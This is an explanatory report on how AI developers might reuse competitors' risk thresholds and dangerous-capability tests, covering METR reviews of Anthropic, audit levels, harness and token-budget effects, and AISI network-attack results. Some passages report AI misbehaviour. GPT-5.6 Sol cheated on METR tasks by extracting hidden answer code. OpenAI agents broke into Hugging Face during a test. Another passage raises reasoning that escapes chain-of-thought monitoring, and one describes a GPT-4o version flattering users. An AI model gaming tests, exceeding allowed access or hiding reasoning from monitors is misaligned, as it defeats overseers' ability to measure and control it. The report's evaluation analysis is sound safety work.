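*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about Claude Opus 4.

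METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning was overconfident. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple misaligned reasoning might never appear in the model's written thoughts, so monitoring could miss it. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original issues.

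METR also described the limits of its access. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The review came out in October, five months after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have affected the release.

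A second case is more useful to a developer thinking of copying a test. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who estimated whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems:

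- The lowest answer on offer was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same option.
- The survey's title and wording told employees that its purpose was to help rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and not the others, which could have pushed the results in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
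- Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, as METR (2026) noted in the summary of its original review.

METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 was therefore probably right, but a competitor that copied the survey would have adopted a test too crude to support such a verdict.

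METR also objected to treating full automation as the danger point. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, progress could speed up enough to cause the harms that worried Anthropic. A better survey would not answer that objection. METR did not examine biology or cyber attack closely, and said it lacked the expertise to do so, so a developer can't cite this review in support of Anthropic's thresholds in those areas.

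Both reviews began with an argument Anthropic wrote. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR reports that it had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. A reviewer that sees evidence from four companies can notice when one omits a test that the others run, which is hard from inside a single company.

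### Compliance reviews and audits

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which establish whether a company does what its framework requires, from adequacy reviews, which establish whether those requirements are enough. A developer deciding whether to adopt a threshold needs an adequacy review, because a company can fully comply with a bad framework. A compliance review helps when the developer plans to rely on a competitor's finding, since there is little reason to trust the finding if the competitor skipped its own procedure.

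Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review. In the simplest, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place. Competitors would learn almost nothing from that. In the middle version, an AI evaluation firm joins the accountants for a yearly review that includes staff interviews, and the company publishes the overall result. The fullest version adds experts in the relevant dangers and access to technical systems, and the company publishes a summary report. In the middle and fullest versions, the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Each step up requires higher fees and more time from lawyers, managers and the staff being interviewed. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

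Audits can go deeper. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor's approval means:

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | There are no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
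| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems, plus safety documents, test logs and staff | The company ran a sample of its tests as described, but deliberate deception could still escape notice |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Even subtle errors are unlikely, and the auditor has looked for deception |
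| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important |

Level 2 is the first at which auditors would repeat some of a company's own tests, so it is the lowest level at which a competitor would learn much about the evidence for a threshold. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best existing practice and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of that year, given some investment. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but were unsure about both.

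Readers can also apply an audit too widely. An auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is well protected, even though the company runs a less protected version internally. Adding a tool or relaxing a filter can also make a finding out of date within days. A competitor should therefore check which model, settings and date an audit covers before relying on it.

### Embedded evaluators

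In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

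An embedded team could watch staff choose a cut-off before they saw the scores, and could hear objections that never reach a published report. It could also raise a problem before release. METR's reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came too late to do that. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers still can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the people affected, and a duty to fix what evaluators find.

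The pledges' value to a competitor depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish, and whether their objections can delay a release. After the pledges, in the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on its pace of development. That review answered one question and doesn't show that either company had an embedded team by then.

### Conduct as evidence

A developer can also look at what a competitor did when its threshold conflicted with its commercial or research goals. If the competitor has delayed a release, held up research or turned away paying customers because of the threshold, the threshold has had some effect. A threshold that has never interfered with the company's plans may be too high, or the company's models may never have come near it. The competitor's test scores can help show which explanation is right.

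OpenAI made a sacrifice when it decided to hold up research on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, but after the Hugging Face break-in it might have paused some work even without a Critical threshold. Suppose an outsider thinks there was a 90% chance of a pause if the threshold guides OpenAI's decisions, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The pause then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.9/0.6), which would raise the outsider's confidence that the threshold guides decisions from 50% to only 60%.

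Repeated decisions are stronger evidence if they have different causes. Three separate pauses with the same ratio would raise that confidence to about 77%. A single decision can also be convincing if the company had little other reason to make it, for example if it delayed a model when there had been no recent incident and a rival had just released a similar one. A dated internal memo in which the company applied the threshold before any public criticism would also help, and a reviewer with private access could confirm that the memo exists.

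Small admissions also provide some evidence. Anthropic's disclosure that it had finished one round of tests three days late did the company little harm, but it suggests that someone there was checking whether it kept its promises.

A competitor needs to see a company's threat model and test results to judge whether the company's threshold is set at the right level, no matter how faithfully the company follows it.

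### Secrets, hazards and paid reviewers

Companies have good reasons to protect some of this evidence. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend limiting what each reviewer can open, recording which files reviewers read, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Banks and cloud companies already let outside firms review their security this way.

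Trade secrecy is also a better reason to refuse some requests than others. In its 2025 report, Anthropic redacted details of how it filters training data, how it trains models, and how its models differ. METR read those passages and agreed that publishing them could help competitors. A decision rule or a record of dissent would usually reveal much less about how to build a model, so a company that withholds either should have to give a more specific reason.

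Hazardous biological detail is harder to share, and Anthropic withheld parts of its threat models for that reason. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, giving the full material to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the model report. This protects the public, but another developer's biologists still can't check the full material for mistakes. A confidential meeting between the two companies' biosecurity specialists could allow some of that checking.

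The most serious of these obstacles is how reviewers are chosen and paid, because a reviewer that depends on a company for access or income has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's evidence on research automation. It let the critical review appear without redactions, but readers can't know whether the possibility of a veto affected how METR wrote it. In future reviews, METR wants companies to have only the right to remove sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

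METR employees helped write STREAM, the compliance-review proposal and the auditing proposal. METR carries out reviews of this kind, so they have an interest in these proposals too. That is a reason to want more than one organisation doing the reviews, but not to reject the proposals.

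## Do a peer's tests give the same answer on another developer's model?

A developer that has checked a competitor's reasons and found them sound may still get a misleading result from the competitor's test if it runs the test under different conditions from those the competitor used to set its cut-off. Suppose a company treats a 50% success rate as a warning sign and lets its models use 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) on each attempt. A second company that copies the 50% cut-off but allows only 10 million tokens probably has a laxer rule, because most models succeed less often with fewer tokens.

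### The software around the model

A harness is the software, tools and settings with which a tester runs a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a clear measurement of how much the harness matters by comparing one model's results with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation runs, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The games don't test for anything dangerous.

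GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In results published the same day, it scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

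OpenAI had found a similar effect on an older model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensing. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages as the record grew, so Sol had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI benefits from higher benchmark scores, but the case for its recommendation is stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker using a product gets the settings the company chose for it.

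ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that it can compare companies' models on equal terms. But to learn whether its own model is dangerous, a developer needs to test it with the harness that works best for that model.

People can badly misread a result if they compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra had scored 62.7%.

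### Token budgets and repeated attempts

The effect of a larger token budget varies so much between tests that a developer can't correct for it with a general rule. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

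Most of these researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and they also reused its results on 71 short hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, so a developer that keeps testing with a small budget may underestimate each new model's ability by more than the last model's.

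McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit several answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 without it. This feedback is realistic for many cyber attacks, because the attacker can see whether an exploit worked. It is less realistic for a written biology plan, whose mistakes may not show up until someone tries it in a laboratory.

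A developer should also find out why the original tester chose its token budget. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. A developer that used the same limit to decide whether its own model was safe would be relying on scores that are too low.

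### Results on a simulated network attack

Several of these conditions interact in AISI's test called The Last Ones. A model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it.

Anterola and colleagues, citing the test's original paper, report that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The 59% probably refers to the number of attack steps completed, because no model in the early tests finished the attack. A gain of that size would take a model from 10 steps to about 16.

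The table combines their figures with AISI's. The last column shows an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks the model would complete over many runs at the full budget.

| Model and date of result | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7, with only 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 | Not tested at full budget |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15, only 5 at full budget | 0–52% |
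| GPT-5.3 Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10, only 5 at full budget | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Not stated | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the numbers of runs at full budget. These numbers matter for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex because their other runs stopped at 10 million tokens and so give little evidence of what the models could do with 100 million.

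Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's April result for GPT-5.5 as 2 in 10. In May, AISI gave 3 in 10 without explaining the change. AISI may have tested a different version of the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* calls the line in AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", but AISI uses only the name "GPT-5.5" in its text.

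The difference could easily be due to chance. A model that succeeds 25% of the time would complete exactly two attacks in ten attempts 28% of the time, and exactly three 25% of the time. But a reader should compare counts from the same month. Anterola and colleagues compare GPT-5.5's April count of 2 with Mythos Preview's May count of 6, which makes Mythos look three times as successful. In AISI's May counts for both models, Mythos is twice as successful.

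### What ten runs can show

The exact interval for 2 successes in 10 runs goes from about 2.5% to 56%. A model with a true success rate of 2.5% would have only about a 2.5% chance of succeeding two or more times, and a model with a true rate of 56% would have about the same chance of succeeding two or fewer times. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

For no successes in 10, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which ten failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

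(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.31

A model that succeeds almost a third of the time could therefore look incapable in a ten-run test. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's true success rate as below 5% after ten failures, but a developer would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%. The model averaged 16 steps, which also suggests that it rarely finishes the attack but doesn't support an exact figure.

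The number of attempts an attacker makes matters too. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer that copies a competitor's cut-off should check whether it applies to the average success rate or to the chance of at least one success.

### A harder test with a different starting point

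AISI's newest results come from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had another run cut short by an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its true success rate above about 74% under these conditions.

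According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router in the test network let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI plans to correct this, so a developer that runs the corrected version in 2027 won't be able to compare its score directly with Astra's. The network also had automated protection but no human security team, so the results don't show that the models could beat a well-staffed defence.

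GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A developer that copied Zero Energy but capped each run at 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of that model's runs, and might have recorded a very capable model as unreliable.

AISI disabled the models' safeguards for this test, so the scores measure what the models can do but not what a member of the public could get them to do. A company that left its model's safeguards on would be measuring refusals as well as ability.

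### Cheating and contaminated tests

Two testers can agree on every setting and still score the same run differently. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the human working time of software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
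|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If a competitor had set a cut-off at 40 hours, Sol would fall below it if cheating counted as failure and far above it if cheating counted as success. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may hide relevant skill, since a model that can break into a test's grading system may also be able to break into other software. Counting it as success would credit the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities.

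An old test can also be misleading on a new model if the questions or answers were in its training data, because the model may reproduce solutions it couldn't have worked out. The competitor's model may not have been trained on that material, particularly if the competitor wrote the test after training it. This contamination usually raises scores, so it casts more doubt on a high score than on a low one. A developer can check for it by writing new tasks of the same kind, as OpenAI did when it built a second test for Astra from recently disclosed browser flaws.

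### Thresholds based on benchmark scores

xAI's biology limit, fewer than one in twenty restricted questions answered, is a test score. Anyone with the questions and the system could check a limit like this without debating what "significant" help means. An exact score also makes it easier to notice when a company has changed its rule, as when xAI removed draft thresholds that Grok 4's cyber results exceeded.

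The main objection is that scores can be easy to compare but fail to reflect how dangerous a model is. A model trained to refuse xAI's questions might still answer the same questions phrased differently. A score can also be less precise than it looks. A system that answered 4 of 100 restricted questions would pass, but the 95% confidence interval for its answer rate on similar questions would run from about 1% to 10%.

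Developers may run the same public benchmark in different ways. Anterola and colleagues report a top score of about 20% on the full version of CyberGym, which contains 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. They also report that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of those tasks with OpenAI's internal harness. Differences in the model, tasks and harness may all have contributed to the gap, so a threshold of "50% on CyberGym" would be meaningless unless it specified the tasks and harness.

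They look for three things in a cyber test: room for models to improve, independent replication, and a direct connection to the risk. Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, has little room left because the best scores are around 93%. AISI's short tasks have a similar problem. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones every time, even with the 2.5 million token limit, so these tasks can no longer measure how much better a stronger model is.

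Once most new models get top scores on a test, a company that keeps the old cut-off must either treat them all as dangerous or explain away the results. A competitor adopting the cut-off at that point would do better to ask for a harder test.

### Why passing and failing are not equally informative

Many tests measure an ability that an attacker needs but that isn't enough by itself. Suppose 95% of models capable of a real attack would pass such a test, and so would 50% of models that aren't. An incapable model is then ten times as likely to fail as a capable one (50% against 5%), so a failure is good evidence that the danger is absent. A capable model is only 1.9 times as likely to pass as an incapable one (95% against 50%), so a pass can't establish that the danger is present.

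A borrowed test can rule out danger only if the developer draws out its model's full ability. If 40% of capable models and 70% of incapable ones failed with a poor harness, a failure would be only 1.75 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one, which is weak evidence that the model is incapable. A developer that borrows such a test therefore needs to elicit its model's abilities at least as well as the competitor did.

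AISI's work includes examples of both problems. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which showed that it could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model's earlier version failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems leading to that equipment, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking the equipment itself. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

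### When a developer can reuse a peer's result

A developer doesn't need to repeat a test if it offers exactly the same model as the company that ran the test, for instance through its own cloud service, and gives users no additional tools, no larger budget and no wider access. The weights are the same, so a sound finding that the model is below a capability threshold still applies.

| What has changed | Can the developer reuse a finding that the model is below the threshold? |
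|---|---|
| Nothing, or access is narrower | Yes, if the original test was sound |
| The company has trained the model further | Only with new tests of the relevant abilities |
| Someone has fine-tuned it on relevant data | No, because it may have gained abilities or lost its refusals |
| It has new tools, such as web access or a way to run code | No, if the tools could help with the dangerous task |
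| It is a different company's model with similar scores | No, though the finding can help in choosing which tests to run first |

When a test finds that a model is dangerous with powerful tools and no safeguards, the developer learns what the weights can do, but narrower access may reduce the risk.

METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks, including automated AI research. When it evaluated a successor, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it applied that conclusion because OpenAI had made no critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do with tools. METR still measured the new model's time horizon.

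### Calibrating a borrowed test

Before trusting a competitor's test on its own model, a developer should run it on a model whose result the competitor has already published:

1. Write down the conditions of the published result, including the version of the test and model, the harness, token budget, safeguards, number of runs, and treatment of cheating.
2. Choose a reference model that scored somewhere in the middle. A model that fails or passes everything can hide large differences between two set-ups.
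3. Decide how large a difference from the published score would be acceptable, then run the reference model under the original conditions.
4. If the scores differ by more than that, read the records of the runs and find out why before testing the new model.
5. Run the new model under the same conditions to compare it with the reference model. Then run it with the best available harness and a larger budget, and use that result to judge whether it may be dangerous.

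The developer may need a version of the reference model without safeguards, which a competitor might not provide. An open-weight model avoids this problem and won't change between the two sets of runs. AISI had tested open-weight models on The Last Ones by July 2026, so a developer with access to the test could start with one of those.

With ten runs, the developer will catch only large errors. If a competitor reported 6 successes in 10 and the developer got 2 in 10, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six even if both set-ups worked equally well (by Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of small counts). The developer could do more runs, and at the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost, 50 would cost about $8,400. That would help, but the competitor's result would still be imprecise because it came from only ten runs. The developer should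 therefore also ask for the number of steps completed in each run, which may show a clear difference in how far the model usually gets even when both set-ups produce a few complete attacks.

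## Does a threshold set for one deployment fit another?

A developer may run a competitor's test correctly, find that its own model is just as capable, and still face a different level of risk. Suppose two models each complete a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. One company offers its model only to security firms whose identities it has checked, while the other publishes the weights. Far more attackers can use the published model, and its developer can't withdraw it.

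### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues put this difference into numbers. They divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and estimate the yearly harm from each:

E[*H*ⱼ] = *N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ

- *j* is the pathway.
- *N*ⱼ is the number of attempts a year.
- *P*ⱼ is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- *h*ⱼ is the average harm a successful attempt does, in dollars for cyber attacks and casualties for biological ones.
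- E[*H*ⱼ] is the expected harm from that pathway in a year.

They estimate this harm once with the AI model and once without it, then add up the differences across all pathways:

Δ*E* = Σⱼ (E[*H*ⱼ] with the model − E[*H*ⱼ] without it)

Δ*E* is the harm the model adds if anyone can use it through a public interface. For any other release condition *r*, they multiply by an exposure factor, *s*ᵣ:

added harm under *r* = *s*ᵣ × Δ*E*

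The factor is 1 for a public interface and less than 1 for narrower access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because people can copy the weights, train them further and remove the safeguards.

In an invented example, a model behind a public interface leads to 200 attacks a year that nobody would have attempted without it. Each has a 5% chance of success, and each success does $2 million of harm. Ten attacks succeed, so the model adds $20 million of harm a year, which is below the developer's limit of $25 million.

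| Release condition | Invented factor | Added harm a year | Within the $25 million limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers | 0.02 | $0.4 million | Yes |
| Public interface | 1 | $20 million | Yes |
| Open weights | 3 | $60 million | No |

The developer can also work backwards from its limit to the highest success rate it could accept:

highest acceptable *P* = limit / (*s*ᵣ × *N* × *h*)

The threshold for the public interface is $25 million / (1 × 200 × $2 million), or 6.25%, and for open weights it is about 2.1%. With vetted customers, even a model that succeeded every time would add only $8 million of harm a year. A company that published its weights but copied the 6.25% threshold from a competitor with a public interface could cause $75 million of harm a year, three times the limit. These figures assume that the number of attempts stays the same, although a more capable model would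 probably attract more attackers.

### The published estimate for cyber attack

Anterola and colleagues applied their method to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, divided that sum among ten pathways, and assumed how much the model would add to each.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm a year |
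|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

A developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access (1/67.9) to keep the added harm under $1 billion. The $1 billion figure comes from California's law on frontier AI, which applies it to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

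The researchers assumed the inputs themselves. They call the exposure factors "uncited author priors" and present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, without claiming that any company's vetting achieves it. The 90% interval for global damage is also wide, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Exposure would have to fall to about 7.4% of public access at the low end and about 0.7% at the high end.

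A developer should be especially wary of using this estimate to choose a capability threshold; it is more useful for comparing release conditions. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other crimes that need little skill. The researchers calculate that a model that never completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm. Its exposure would have to fall to about 2%, close to the 1.5% for Mythos Preview.

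The exposure factors also depend on the attacker. Anterola and colleagues break each one down as:

*s* = *A* × *C* × *T* × *D* + *L*

*A* is the attackers' access to the model, *C* is how much of its ability they can use, *T* is how much work they can put through it, *D* is the chance that the developer fails to detect them, and *L* covers leakage. For vetted customers, the factor is 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who rarely pass identity checks, and 0.09 for state hackers, who can pose as legitimate users. Even if the exact numbers are wrong, vetting probably does much more to stop the least skilled attackers than to stop state hackers. A developer that borrows a threshold from a competitor with vetted customers should find out which kind of attacker the competitor was worried about.

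### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues did not calculate a biology threshold because they had no real-world data for any of the three quantities. For cyberattacks, they could use breach reports and simulated networks. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts a year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check their estimates against past attacks.

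The available tests also cover only part of an attack. Anterola and colleagues describe six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of passing each. Models already score near the maximum on some planning tests, but there is much less evidence about the practical stages, such as obtaining materials.

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 10% chance of passing each of three practical stages. Perfect planning advice would double the overall chance of success, but only from 0.05% to 0.1%. That increase could still be serious if many people tried or if one success killed millions, but nobody can measure how many would try or how many would die. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, similarly describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path,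 and the risk of the whole path as very hard to test.

Anterola and colleagues warn against assuming that the practical barriers will last, because laboratory automation and specialised biology tools are already weakening them. Attackers may also have several ways past a barrier. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, someone who can try both has a 19% chance of getting through. A developer can't yet calculate an exposure factor for biology with any confidence, but it can compare its deployment with its competitor's.

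### Comparing two deployments

| What to compare | A borrowed threshold may be too lax if the developer borrowing it... |
|---|---|
| Users and their skills | has expert users, and the threshold covers only help to novices |
| Access | lets anyone in, while its competitor checks identities |
| Tools and autonomy | lets the model run code or act without approval, while its competitor does not |
| Fine-tuning | lets customers train the model further |
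| Languages | serves people in languages in which nobody has tested the safeguards |
| Monitoring | can't see or block harmful requests |
| Ability to withdraw the model | can't patch the model or take it back |
| Security of weights | is easier to steal from |
| Internal use | gives its own AI agents more freedom or wider access to computer systems |
| Similar models already available | would be the first to offer the ability in this form |

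The opposite difference is a reason to ask whether the threshold is too strict.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be specific to their context. It describes two cases from 2025 with very different attackers. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A threshold that considers only novices would have covered only the first case.

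Unskilled users of open weights can still pose a risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. But they may not need to do it themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, but open-weight models vary widely in size. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others.

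When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber attack, it described what the model could do "with the right tools and access". A company that offers a similar model as a simple chatbot can withhold those tools, but a company that publishes the weights has to assume somebody will add them.

Somebody will probably also fine-tune the model. In the study Guerra describes, RAND researchers found that several open-weight models were about as capable as frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly easy. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most it could do after a well-resourced group fine-tuned it. Part of this advice also applies to companies that keep their weights private, because customers have overridden safeguards through fine-tuning services.

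A developer can reduce this problem by removing dangerous material from the training data, since a model can't easily recover knowledge it never had. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that some studies greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, but one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss didn't work. They also say that filtering is difficult partly because internet text is in many languages. A company whose customers mostly write in Hindi or Arabic should test its safeguards in those languages, even if a competitor's English results are excellent.

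**Monitoring and withdrawal.** A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. According to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic closed several accounts in 2026 after users hid their location and the purpose of sensitive biology work. Anthropic couldn't tell whether they meant any harm. The case shows that people can get round access restrictions and that monitoring can catch some of them. Anthropic could not have cut off these users' access if they had downloaded the model and run it themselves.

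A company can also correct a model it hosts. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer that can't withdraw a model needs stronger evidence that it is safe before releasing it.

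**Weights and internal use.** If someone steals a model's weights and publishes them, vetting customers no longer limits who can use the model. In the invented example above, vetted access adds $0.4 million of harm a year. A 5% chance that the weights leak at the start of the year raises expected harm to about $3.4 million (0.95 × $0.4 million + 0.05 × $60 million). A small company with weaker security than its competitor could therefore face several times the risk with the same model and customers.

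Anterola and colleagues put exposure from internal use at almost zero, which may be reasonable for misuse by outsiders but doesn't cover what a model does by itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a threshold that applied only when a model went on sale would have applied too late. For unauthorised actions and automated AI research, developers should compare how much freedom they give their models internally before they compare their customers.

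Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. A developer making this comparison needs to consider how people can get the other model. For an attacker, an equally capable rival model behind filters and identity checks is a poor substitute for weights that anyone can download. Even when a similar open-weight model exists, the developer still has to decide whether that justifies weaker safeguards.

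### When a threshold is too lax

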